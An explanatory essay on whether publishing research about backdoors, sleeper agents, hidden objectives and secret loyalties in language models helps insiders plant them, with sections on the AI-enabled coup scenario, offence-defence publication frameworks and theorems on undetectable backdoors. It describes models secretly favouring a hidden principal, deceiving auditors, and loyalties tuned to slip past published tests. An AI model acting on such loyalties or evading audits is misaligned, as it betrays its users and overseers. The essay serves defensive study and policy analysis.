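# Does Published Research on Backdoors and Hidden Objectives Help Insiders Plant Secret Loyalties in AI Systems?

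## What secret loyalties are and why research on them is dual use

A secret loyalty is a disposition that someone deliberately puts into an AI model to make it advance a specific actor's interests, without disclosing this to the people who run, test or use the model. That actor, called the principal, could be a person, a company or a state. AI safety researchers now deliberately train models to have secret loyalties and other hidden behaviour, and publish the results, mostly so that others can learn to detect such behaviour before it appears in an important system.

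Research on secret loyalties is dual use, meaning that it has both protective and harmful uses. An auditor who reads that a planted loyalty got past a certain test learns that the test is not enough. Someone inside an AI company who wants to plant a loyalty can use the same finding to help do so. Whether publication helps the auditor or the insider more depends on what the paper contains and on what the insider already knew or could do.

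### How hidden behaviour gets into a language model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict what comes next in a text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes development as a series of stages, which often overlap and which different developers sometimes carry out. Developers and data workers first collect and clean a huge number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, the model predicts the next word (strictly, the next word fragment) of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. This process repeats on an enormous scale. A pre-trained model can continue any text but makes a poor assistant. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the same weights further, using a much smaller set of chosen examples and scores for the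 model's answers. Fine-tuning includes safety training, which discourages harmful or dishonest answers. The developer then tests the model, deploys it and usually keeps updating it.

A finished language model's behaviour is encoded in billions of weights rather than written down as a list of rules, and developers learn about it mainly by running the model and looking at its outputs. The model therefore has no malicious line for a colleague to find, as they can when reviewing an ordinary program.

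In a hypothetical case, a school district uses a language model to help buy paper and desks. Staff paste in the quotes, and the model compares them and recommends one. Somebody wants the model to favour a supplier called Tarn.

That person could try data poisoning, which means changing a model's training data to give it unwanted behaviour. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses the word poisoning for any attack during the training stage, and traces the first known case to 2006, against software that generated signatures of computer worms. Early attacks made a system worse at everything, which its owners could see in its performance scores. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. NIST dates the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues made image classifiers that worked normally except on pictures carrying a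 small patch. A backdoored purchasing assistant would normally compare quotes fairly but would recommend Tarn whenever a certain order code appeared in the request, so a tester who never typed the code would not see the problem.

Now suppose the developer, unaware of the backdoor, trains the assistant again, rewarding fair comparisons and penalising favouritism. This may remove the backdoor. If the assistant is then fair in every test but still recommends Tarn when the code appears, it is a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears and whose triggered behaviour survives safety training.

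A hidden objective is a goal that a model has learned in training and does not reveal when asked. It needs no trigger, and nobody has to benefit from it. For example, a purchasing assistant might steer every purchase towards the quote with the longest product description and deny doing so.

A secret loyalty has a beneficiary. In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Joe Kwon (2026) distinguishes it from a backdoor by what the attacker has to specify in advance. For a backdoor, the attacker specifies the behaviour itself ("when the code appears, recommend Tarn"), while for a secret loyalty, the attacker specifies a goal ("advance Tarn's interests") and leaves the model to work out what serves it. This requires much more of the model, which has to represent who Tarn is and what Tarn wants, recognise an opportunity, judge whether acting on it is prudent, and choose a suitable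 action. A loyal purchasing assistant might recommend Tarn outright in one conversation and in the next suggest a delivery deadline that only Tarn can meet.

These terms overlap. For example, a secret loyalty that activates only when the model is given a password is also a backdoor, and if it survives safety training, the model is also a sleeper agent.

Under the definition in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), a secret loyalty must be both undisclosed and intended. A sales assistant on Tarn's own website that openly pushes Tarn's desks is loyal, but not secretly. The paper suggests that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties like this. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, the same researchers' summary of the paper, gives an example where intent is the issue. In July 2025, people using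 the chatbot Grok 4 discovered that it sometimes checked Elon Musk's opinions before replying to a contentious political question. Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, said this was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its origin. If that is right, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty in the strict sense, though users would have had a hard time telling that from its answers.

### Two dimensions

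Kwon and colleagues sort secret loyalties along two dimensions, and the other kinds of hidden behaviour fit on the same map. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the behaviour comes out, from a single password up to a model that weighs every interaction for a chance to help its principal. Action breadth is how much the model decides for itself, from one action fixed in advance up to whatever would serve the principal best. For the purchasing assistant, the four corners look like this:

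| | Fixed action | Action the model selects |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation** | Recommends Tarn when the order code appears | When the order code appears, works out what would help Tarn most in this purchase |
| **Broad activation** | Puts Tarn at the top of every list | Watches every conversation for a chance to help Tarn, and otherwise compares quotes fairly |

The classic backdoor belongs in the top left corner. Sleeper agents can fall anywhere along the top row, because by definition they wait for a trigger, but what they then do can be simple or elaborate. Their distinguishing feature is that they survive safety training, which neither dimension measures. A hidden objective usually sits towards the bottom right, since a goal applies wherever it is relevant and doesn't specify how to achieve it.

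Secret loyalties can fall anywhere on the map. In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a research note for the organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson (2026) singles out two as most dangerous: the loyalty that a password switches on, after which the model uses its full judgement (top right), and the loyalty that is always on (bottom right). He adds a case that fits the map awkwardly, a password that removes a model's safeguards so that it obeys whatever instructions follow. Whoever knows the password supplies the goal, so the model has no fixed principal. Davidson finds this case a lot less worrying than the other two, but possibly much harder to defend against.

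Published experiments have covered narrow secret loyalties better than broad ones. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained the first narrow loyalties into small open models. Kwon and colleagues treat it as an open question whether anyone can build broader ones with current methods, but Dave Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, attributes most of the danger to those broader loyalties. An insider who searched the literature in mid-2026 would therefore have found demonstrations of the less dangerous variants but mainly descriptions of the more dangerous ones.

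A behaviour's position on the map also affects which detection methods could work. Neural Cleanse, an early method for image classifiers, computes the smallest change to the inputs that would force each possible output. A trigger acts as a short cut, so an output that needs a suspiciously small change is probably the target of a backdoor. Kwon points out that an always-on loyalty may leave no such short cut, because the model's own reading of the situation sets it off. But defenders looking for a loyalty have fewer possibilities to search, since only a limited number of actors could plausibly have a frontier model trained in their favour, while a trigger can be almost anything. Banerjee guesses that there are about 25 high-priority principals, and some 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if the list includes every technical insider at the leading companies.

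The school district could therefore run a simple check by giving the assistant identical quotes, swapping the suppliers' names, and seeing whether the recommendation follows the name. Kwon warns that such checks take more work than they seem to. One run confirms a known trigger, but confirming a loyalty requires many different contexts and a way to distinguish steady favouritism from noise. If the loyalty activates only when a password is present, swapping names won't reveal it unless the password is included too.

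### The coup scenario and the people on the inside

A purchasing assistant that favours Tarn costs a school district some money. Researchers worry about the same mechanism because AI systems might also do the work of soldiers and officials. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, also from Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let one person or a very small group seize a state, even an established democracy. They reason that rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and that these people's reluctance has been a check on power throughout history. AI that can replace them would remove that check.

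They name three risk factors. Institutions might adopt AI systems that are openly loyal to their leader. A few people might gain exclusive access to AI that is highly skilled at strategy, weapons design or hacking. And AI systems might have hard-to-detect secret loyalties, so a military system could pass its security tests and later carry out a coup for someone outside the chain of command.

Secret loyalties could be hard to detect, according to this argument. Once AI systems do most of the work of developing new AI systems, a chief executive could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal, with few or no human employees around to notice. That generation would then pass the loyalty on to the one it builds. The loyalty may therefore have been planted inside the company years before an army buys and inspects a model, when nobody thought of the model as a weapon. The inspectors may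 also have weaker AI than the company, or too little access to the model's internals and training data.

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Davidson argues that a coup might need only a minority of AI systems to be secretly loyal. He draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who holds that a military coup succeeds by creating a shared expectation that it has already succeeded. On that view, if 10% of the systems are secretly loyal and the other 90% default to doing nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10% could be enough.

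All of this depends on AI far more capable than what existed when the three wrote in April 2025. They acknowledged this, and added that secretly inserting a loyalty into a prominent model would have been very difficult at the time. Some of the preconditions are now closer to being met. A year later, Kwon and colleagues described frontier models that serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and increasingly automate the development of their successors. Still, the coup argument relies on a series of plausible steps, several of which could fail, and nobody has measured the probability of any of them. Detection may improve as fast as concealment, as the coup report acknowledges. Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, partly because a plot at one company is unlikely to have corrupted its rivals' models too, so a government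 can have models from several companies check one another. That defence weakens if one company gets far ahead of the others, which he thinks is more likely than not.

Insiders are the main concern in nearly every version of this scenario. An insider is anyone with legitimate access to an AI developer's models, data or training systems, including executives. NIST says poisoning attacks are difficult to mount in the real world because they require control over the training process. That difficulty applies to outsiders. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defences against such attacks, says insiders have direct access to training infrastructure and data. Banerjee also worries about foreign states, though he expects them to work largely through insiders of their own.

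Banerjee lists the advantages that company leaders have even over other insiders: they can reach the training systems, use versions of the models without safeguards, and get around security and monitoring rules, and their jobs will be among the last that AI takes over. He doubts that a lone researcher could instil a loyalty without a lot of help from AI. The effect of publication depends on which insider is meant, because they lack different things. A training engineer already has the technical skill but might lack the authority to act unobserved, which no paper can supply. An executive has that authority and would probably leave the technical work to others or to an AI system.

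### Why anyone builds such models on purpose

Biologists breed mice and fruit flies with diseases in order to study those diseases. Hubinger, Schiefer, Denison and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic proposed doing the same with AI in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. In AI research, a model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a harmful trait to study that trait.

They first argue that a model good at deceiving its developers will also pass their tests, so running the tests on models whose traits are unknown can't show how well the tests work. With a model organism, researchers know which trait they planted. They can count how often an auditing method finds it, or apply safety training and see whether it goes away.

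They also wanted to know how likely such traits are to arise by accident, and some model organisms are better evidence of this than others. When researchers explicitly train the bad behaviour in, they show only that a model is capable of it. The evidence is strongest when the behaviour appears in ordinary training, or even in training designed to prevent it. The amount of artificial steering an experiment needs is therefore a rough measure of how far off the real failure is.

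Secret loyalties change this reasoning because a real one would also be deliberate. Having to train a loyalty in explicitly doesn't make an experiment less realistic, since an attacker would do the same (although an attacker at a frontier company would also have to get the result past colleagues and audits). Researchers can therefore learn more about the threat from such an experiment than from a comparable one on accidental deception, but its methods section is also closer to a set of instructions. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues considered objections to their programme, including that the model organisms might themselves do harm, which they judged unlikely for that generation of models as long as nobody released the organisms publicly. They did not include the risk that a reader might copy the method. That omission is understandable for accidental misalignment, since hardly anyone wants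 an AI that deceives its own makers for its own purposes, but a particular person might very much want an AI that is secretly loyal to them.

Davidson argues for doing the research anyway, and for doing it before the danger is acute. Defenders need time to improve their techniques, forecast when serious attacks will become feasible, and learn which security measures are worth funding. If a company will need a tamper-proof record of all its training data, for example, it has to start building one well in advance. Forecasts can also need revising quickly. In January 2026, Davidson guessed that black-box audits, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, could probably catch a secret loyalty. In May, Lamerton and Roger reported that such audits mostly failed to catch the narrow loyalties they tested. They used small models, so the audits might perform differently on frontier systems, but the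 result was still useful to any defender relying on Davidson's guess.

### What a paper can give away

The harm a publication might do is its uplift, meaning how much more likely an actor is to succeed than if it had not been published. A paper on hidden behaviour contains several kinds of knowledge that differ considerably in whom they help.

The most basic thing a paper can show is that something is possible. It might report only that somebody trained a purchasing assistant to favour one supplier and that customers failed to notice. An insider who had never considered this now has the idea and some confidence that the effort would not be wasted, while a school district that uses such an assistant has a reason to check it. By the tenth demonstration of the same thing, neither learns much.

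Papers may also report how hard it was to plant a backdoor or hidden objective, including how much data and computing power it took, how often it failed, and whether it got easier or harder with larger models. Someone plotting an attack can use these results to decide whether to try. Defenders can use them to decide what to guard and whom to watch, since an attack that needs a whole team calls for different precautions from one that a single engineer can finish over a weekend. If the work proves very hard, publishing that may discourage attempts.

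Defenders can also use the details of an attacker's procedure, meaning the composition of the data, the training settings and the choice of trigger, even though these seem the obvious thing to withhold. Banerjee suggests that defenders could run the procedure themselves, study the traces it leaves in a model, and then look for those traces in other models. He calls this a weak claim about what is possible. It would work only for procedures the defenders know about.

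Knowledge of which tests miss the behaviour is the hardest to handle, because it is often the main finding of a defensive paper. Auditors who rely on a weak test urgently need to know about its weakness. But Davidson suggests that an attacker who can practise against the defender's audits may have a very strong advantage. If so, he thinks AI companies should perhaps restrict some details of their audits even internally. Also reporting which tests succeed shifts the balance somewhat towards defenders. For instance, Lamerton and Roger found that monitoring the training data picked out poisoned examples, while questioning the finished model did not.

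The last category is artefacts, which researchers release alongside the text, such as trained models, datasets and code. They need separate treatment because they save labour as well as convey information. An auditor can practise on a small, secretly loyal research model without knowing how it was made, but an insider could hardly pass that model off as a company's flagship product. Training data and code are easier to adapt to other models.

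When a reader of *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* commented that the work seemed "very dual use", one of its authors, speaking personally, agreed. The author suggested building the model organisms and publishing what is learned from studying them, but not how they were produced. The agenda itself calls for model organisms as shared infrastructure, under standards of responsible disclosure. Laboratories could follow both proposals by sharing the models and withholding the training methods, but other researchers would then be unable to repeat the training and check whether the result depended on some quirk of it.

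## A framework for judging whether a publication helps attackers or defenders

Deciding whether to publish a paper on secret loyalties requires comparing how much it would help attackers with how much it would help defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) describe the factors to consider in this comparison in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Their framework covers AI research in general and predates the work on secret loyalties, but most of it still applies.

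Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after an argument about GPT-2, a text generator whose larger versions OpenAI held back in 2019 because people might use them to mass-produce fake news. Critics replied that a determined attacker could rebuild the model, and two master's students did so to make the point. Others said that openness would help defenders prepare. Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that these arguments came from computer security, where they often hold because programmers can usually fix a software flaw quickly and completely. They wanted to know under what conditions the arguments would hold in other fields. They took the idea of an offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with defending, from international relations and applied it to pieces of knowledge.

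To illustrate these factors, suppose researchers train a purchasing assistant to be secretly loyal to the supplier Tarn, then publish both the training method and a test that exposes the loyalty.

### What an attacker gains

Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have acquired the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. They might work out the method themselves or learn it from one another. Someone planting a loyalty in a company's model has good reason to tell nobody, so such sharing is probably rare, except perhaps inside an intelligence service with recruits at several companies. Other researchers might also publish the same method, but Shevlane and Dafoe argue for ignoring that possibility.

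Attackers must also come across the paper, understand it and be able to apply it. Publications range from those that contain everything an attacker needs to those that are useless without a lot of money and further expertise. The Tarn paper would fall well short of what someone at a frontier company needs, because its method works on a small research model and it doesn't explain how to run unauthorised training on the company's main model without colleagues noticing.

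### What a defender gains

Defenders, like attackers, might have had the knowledge anyway, and they also have to be able to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish between gaining an insight that helps build a defence and learning only that a problem exists. A warning is redundant when a technology has one obvious misuse, but when a technology has many hidden weaknesses, news of any one of them is valuable. AI companies' security teams presumably know by now that secret loyalties are possible, so the Tarn paper helps them mainly through its test.

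A publication can also bring in people to work on solutions. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) asked when a government should release information that terrorists could use. They described how official reports on weak defences at American nuclear power plants helped to overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards. A paper on failed audits might put similar pressure on AI companies. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* is written for researchers instead, and lists projects that people could start immediately.

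Defenders' effort is wasted if no good solution exists. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a superficial change would remove the weakness or whether it is fundamental to the system, whether defenders can detect the attack, and whether detecting it is enough to stop or deter it. Nuclear weapons are their extreme case, because the blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build a better bunker.

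Even a solution that works may be too expensive to deploy widely. In 2003, a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which had to be done lock by lock in buildings all over the world. Solutions are easier to deploy when one party can apply them centrally, as a website's owner can by changing its code.

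Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), which applies the framework to the release of whole models, still calls this conclusion tentative because so many factors influence the balance. The main argument for the conclusion is that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no one can patch.

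This reason for pessimism is weaker for secret loyalties. Only a few companies train frontier models, so only they would need to adopt a good new test, and millions of people would not have to change how they live. It is much less certain that a good enough test can exist.

### Which insiders are in the Goldilocks zone

A publication has the greatest effect on people who are skilled enough to use its findings but not to have discovered them on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the Goldilocks zone.

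The width of the zone depends on how hard the knowledge is to discover and to use. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, almost everyone able to apply it benefits from publication, including very capable people. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Einstein case". At the other extreme is the "script kiddie" case, named after novices who break into computers with programs that others wrote. In this case the knowledge takes so little skill to use that the zone includes people with hardly any. One publication can contain both kinds of knowledge. Its central insight is most useful to experts who narrowly missed it, and its code is most useful to weaker programmers, because a strong one could rewrite the code from the paper's description.

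A leading alignment researcher who turned against their employer would mostly be above the zone. They may have built similar models themselves, and would learn little about training from a paper like the Tarn one. They could still learn from an unexpected result, such as the failure of a widely trusted test.

Ordinary engineers are the most likely to be in this zone. *AI Integrity* points out that junior engineers work directly on training data and model weights, and attract less attention within the company than executives do. They may lack the specialised knowledge that a paper supplies, but they have the background to understand it. However, if a lone insider would also need a lot of help from AI, as Banerjee suspects in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a paper alone won't bring an engineer into the zone.

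An executive with no technical skill is below the zone, since they could not apply the paper if they read it. But their authority, according to *AI Integrity*, can let them pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. What matters, then, is the skill of whoever does the technical work for them. If that is a trusted engineer, publication helps the two of them about as much as it would help the engineer alone.

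Banerjee expects the attacker to use one of the company's own automated AI researchers instead. A paper would help an executive whose AI system could follow a published method but not devise one. It would make little difference once the system could devise the method itself. When the attacker is an executive, the harm from publication may therefore rise as AI improves and later fall.

### How a detection method becomes a guide to what to avoid

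Shevlane and Dafoe use the word transferability for how easily defensive knowledge converts into offensive knowledge, or the reverse. Their example is Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington built to generate fake news so that they could learn to detect it. The Grover team found that if they discarded the articles their detector flagged, the remaining ones were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same. Defenders could partly counter this by training the detector on many of the remaining articles, but they would first have to obtain them.

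A published test for secret loyalties can also help an insider, who can privately adjust a planted loyalty until the test misses it. A paper that reports only how often a test succeeds helps the insider less than one that releases the test.

Knowledge of attacks can also help defenders. Banerjee suggests repeating an attacker's procedure to learn what traces it leaves. He adds that attackers will often want to confirm that the loyalty they planted has taken hold, so they need a way to detect it, which defenders might also find. This limits how well an attacker can hide a loyalty, although someone who knows the password or the principal has a much easier search than an auditor who knows neither.

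Authors can try to help defenders more than attackers through what they release. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest putting extra work into defensive tools and publishing those, or circulating sensitive material only among scientists. The second suggestion works poorly against insiders, because a trusted circle of AI safety researchers would include employees of frontier companies. A paper kept from the general public would still reach some of the people who could misuse it.

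### A worked example with invented numbers

Some arithmetic shows how these factors interact. All the numbers here are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Let *p* be the chance that an insider who tries to install a loyalty succeeds, and *d* the chance that the company then detects it. The chance that an attempt ends in an undetected loyalty is

*p*(1 − *d*).

If *p* is 0.4 and *d* is 0.3, this comes to 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.28.

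Now the Tarn paper comes out. Suppose it raises an ordinary engineer's *p* to 0.5. To keep the overall chance at 0.28, the company must miss only 56% of installed loyalties, so *d* has to rise from 0.3 to 0.44. A leading researcher learns less from the paper, and their *p* goes up only to 0.42. In that case *d* has to reach only about 0.33. In general, if publication changes *p* to *p*′, the break-even level of detection is

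*d*′ = 1 − (*p*/*p*′)(1 − *d*).

The improvement in detection needed to offset a paper depends on the ratio of the new *p* to the old one and on how much the company already detects. If an insider had almost no chance before the paper, detection may therefore have to improve a lot, even if the insider's chance afterwards is still modest. When *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.5, a company that already catches 90% of loyalties needs to catch 92%, while a company that catches none needs to catch 20%.

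So far the insider has read only the half of the paper about training. Suppose the test described in the other half raises *d* to 0.5 against an insider who doesn't know about it, but only to 0.35 against one who has read about it and adapted.

| | *p* | *d* | Chance of an undetected loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| After, insider has not adapted to the test | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
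| After, insider has adapted to the test | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.325 |

The paper reduces the danger from an insider who doesn't adapt to the test and increases it from one who does. With these numbers, publication reduces the expected danger only if the chance that the insider adapts is below 40%. An engineer who found the training method in the paper has very likely read about the test too, so it seems optimistic to assume they haven't adapted. However, a loyalty that has to get past the test may be harder to install. If adapting brings *p* back down to 0.4, the result is 0.26, slightly better than before publication.

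The risk of detection can also discourage people from trying. If ten insiders would each make an attempt, then at the original 0.28 per attempt they produce 2.8 undetected loyalties on average. If publication raises *p* to 0.5 but *d* to only 0.4, which is below break-even, each attempt has a 0.30 chance of ending in an undetected loyalty. The average still falls to 2.4 if the greater risk of getting caught deters two of the ten. If two more people instead get the idea from the paper, the average rises to 3.6.

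A test deters only people who know it exists and believe it works, which is a reason to publicise its success rates even when researchers keep the test itself private. Deterrence also requires a penalty. Banerjee wants companies to prepare a credible response to an attempt as well as a way to detect it. *AI Integrity* predicts that insiders who are caught will face prosecution, but adds that US computer-fraud law is untested against employees who use legitimate access to subvert a model.

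The formula assumes a single attempt. If failed attempts go unnoticed and the insider keeps trying, they will eventually succeed, and the chance of an undetected loyalty is 1 − *d*, or 0.7 in the original case. A higher *p* then only saves the insider time, by reducing the average number of attempts from 2.5 to 2, so even a small improvement in detection would leave the company better off.

### Whether "someone else would publish it" counts

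Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish a risky paper should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They think researchers should not consider whether another group would soon publish the same result, or whether the paper adds little to the existing literature, although researchers often use these arguments to defend publishing.

Decisions that are harmless individually can cause harm together. Suppose three groups have found the Tarn method, and any one paper would raise an engineer's *p* from 0.4 to 0.5. Each group expects the other two to publish and concludes that its own paper will change nothing. All three publish, *p* rises to 0.5, and each group can truthfully say that this would have happened without its paper.

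Developers of AI models now face a similar choice. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes safety policies that let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. The total risk stays the same only for some kinds of harm, and only if the company has judged the competitor's model correctly, which is difficult. Standards may also slip gradually without anyone noticing. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each new model can look safe compared with those already available while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Research groups have the same trouble judging one another, since they seldom know exactly what a rival's unfinished paper contains.

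But each group controls only its own decision to publish. If a rival is going to publish the same method next week, withholding a paper won't keep the method from an insider, and it may deprive defenders of a better test. A commenter on the blog post *Marginal risk is BS*, which attacks this kind of reasoning among AI developers, shows how little one participant can add to the total risk. The commenter imagines developers who each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI and only a 10% chance of making it safe. With two developers, the chance of disaster is 86.4%, and a third raises it to 89.28%. The commenter agrees that the calculation ignores the possibility of coordination, which Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to keep open.

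Their rule is most convincing for unpublished results, where a group's restraint might persuade others and a rival's plans are uncertain. It is less convincing for results already in print, because the decision to publish them has been made. If the existing literature has already raised the engineer's *p* to 0.5, another paper with the same method leaves it there and affects security mainly through *d*. Ignoring that literature would mean attributing harm from earlier papers to the new one.

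Shevlane and Dafoe would probably answer that small additions accumulate. They advise researchers to assess a whole line of work and what it is likely to lead to, since critics once dismissed worries about GPT-2 because its output was hard to steer, and later models soon began to fix that. An author with one finished paper should compare it with what insiders can already read, while a funder or laboratory deciding whether to support ten more such papers should compare having all ten with having none.

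### What the framework leaves out

Shevlane and Dafoe chose to consider only deliberate misuse in detail and to leave out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public scrutiny of laboratories. A paper that scores badly on security might still be worth publishing for those reasons. They also assign no weights to their factors, so two careful people could agree on every factor and still disagree about the paper.

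*Link and commentary*, a blog post about the framework, notes that the framework never explicitly discusses global catastrophes. Under the framework, greater potential harm amplifies the effects of disclosure in both directions, so equal gains for defenders and attackers cancel out, even if attackers gain first. This may be reasonable for a fake-news generator, because defenders can catch up later. After a coup, they might not get the chance, so it matters much more which side benefits first. This favours publishing early, in line with Davidson's case for doing the research early, provided that defenders use the time.

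The framework also treats attackers and defenders as different people. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that the companies that train models are among the most likely to misuse alignment methods, because they choose the training data and objectives, and their users can't see those choices. If the attacker is the chief executive, the people who run the company's audits work for the attacker. A published test that catches half of all secret loyalties in an experiment might catch none at that company, because nobody would be allowed to run it properly.

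Shevlane and Dafoe expect that the defenders will sometimes be large technology companies with enough expertise to discover a result themselves, which reduces the value of publishing it. But when the threat comes from the top of such a company, the defenders who matter are its customers, other companies and the government. They have no access to its internal research, so a published paper may be the only way they learn what to test for.

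## What mathematics proves about undetectable backdoors

Publishing a test for backdoors can help customers and governments only if a good enough test can exist. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under certain standard cryptographic assumptions, no such test can exist for some models and some kinds of access. Other researchers have since proved that defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, or recognise its trigger when it appears in an input.

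### What "undetectable" means

The 2022 theorems are about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "reject". Anyone with the backdoor's secret key can change any input slightly to reverse the classifier's answer. If a school district's purchasing assistant only accepted or rejected quotes, a key holder at the supplier Tarn could alter a few characters in a rejected quote and get it accepted.

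Let *M* be a model from an honest training procedure and *M*′ a model from a tampered one. A test *D* examines a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

|Pr[*D*(*M*) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*M*′) = 1]| ≤ negl(*n*).

The left-hand side is the test's advantage, which is the difference between how often it flags clean models and how often it flags backdoored ones. A test that flags 30% of both has an advantage of zero and can't distinguish them. The security parameter *n* sets how hard the underlying cryptographic problem is. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*³. The term negl(*n*) is a quantity that eventually falls below 1 divided by any polynomial, as 2⁻ⁿ does. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the number of repetitions needed grows faster than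 any polynomial.

In the black-box version of the definition, the test can use only the model's inputs and outputs, while in the white-box version it receives the complete model, including every weight. In both versions, the backdoored model has to be about as accurate as a clean one, because otherwise measuring its accuracy would reveal the backdoor.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

| What the test can see | Models covered | Assumption |
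|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Classifiers from any training procedure | One-way functions exist |
| All weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer, built on random Fourier features | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| All weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | Sparse PCA, a statistical problem, is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on such functions, though nobody has proved that they exist. Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid, and much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on their difficulty. Random Fourier features and random ReLU units are two ways of building a network whose first layer is random and where training adjusts only the later layers.

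The black-box theorem applies to any classifier. No efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even by reading the weights. The theorem doesn't rule out that a tester who reads the weights could notice that someone has tampered with the model. The paper also proves that anyone can rewrite a neural network, without changing its behaviour or greatly increasing its size, so that further training by the usual method doesn't change it at all. A customer therefore can't count on a little retraining to remove a backdoor.

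The white-box theorems are much narrower. They cover networks with one hidden layer and random features, whereas modern networks have many layers and developers normally train all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues called these results a proof of concept and left open whether the white-box backdoors would survive further training. In one summary, they wrote that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", which is broader than what they proved about tests that can read the weights.

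*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the white-box result to deep networks. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. It defeats even tests with unlimited computing power. However, the network must have a random first layer that training never changes, and its later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. If the first layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*, a test's advantage in detecting the backdoor is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Compressing a million numbers into 100 would limit the advantage to about 1%, which is small but not negligible in the formal sense.

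Bogdanov and colleagues also report that someone without the key to the 2022 lattice-based backdoor can efficiently do better than the key's owner at finding inputs that fool the model. They add that a 2024 extension to language models is far from practical. It requires even the honest models to contain deliberately scrambled programs, which ordinary language models don't. None of these theorems rules out white-box detection in a language model trained in the usual way.

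### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces a defence against backdoors that works without detecting them. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you knew they were there. One of its examples is close to a secret loyalty. A tax authority buys a model that screens filings for fraud, and the vendor has hidden a whitelist of favoured people whose filings always pass.

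The defender can query a suspect model *f* and may also have correctly labelled examples. It uses these to produce a new model *g*, which must be accurate and must come from almost the same probability distribution as a clean model the defender would have accepted. This clean distribution doesn't depend on *f*. In the strongest version of the definition, the two distributions differ by only a negligible amount, so whatever the attacker put into *f* has almost no influence on *g*. The procedure must also take fewer resources than training a new model from scratch, or there would be no reason to use it.

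Suppose the correct answer is a fair price that depends linearly on *n* features of an order. The defender wants the price for one order, *x*\*, but the attacker may have corrupted the model's answers for *x*\* and all similar orders. So the defender picks two random orders that lie on a straight line with *x*\*, each of which looks typical when taken alone. An accurate model is probably right about both. The defender draws a line through the two answers to find the price at *x*\*, repeats this with other pairs and takes the median. The attacker can't defeat this method by corrupting the answers to typical orders, because that would make the model visibly inaccurate.

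The number of queries doesn't grow with *n*, and the defender needs no labelled examples, whereas learning the prices from scratch would take at least on the order of *n* examples. However, the method amplifies errors. To guarantee an answer within δ of the ideal one, the basic version needs a model within δ/(20*n*) on most orders. With 50 features, a cleaned price accurate to $10 requires an original accurate to one cent. A refined version reduces this amplification if the errors in the true labels are not malicious. A similar method works when the correct answers follow a polynomial, but errors grow very quickly with its degree.

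For some yes-or-no tasks, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* shows how to clean the whole model at once. Any function of yes-or-no inputs is a weighted sum of patterns, each depending on whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are "yes". The method applies if every combination of inputs is equally likely and the correct answers are close to a function whose weights are each either zero or at least some threshold τ in size. Shallow decision trees have this property.

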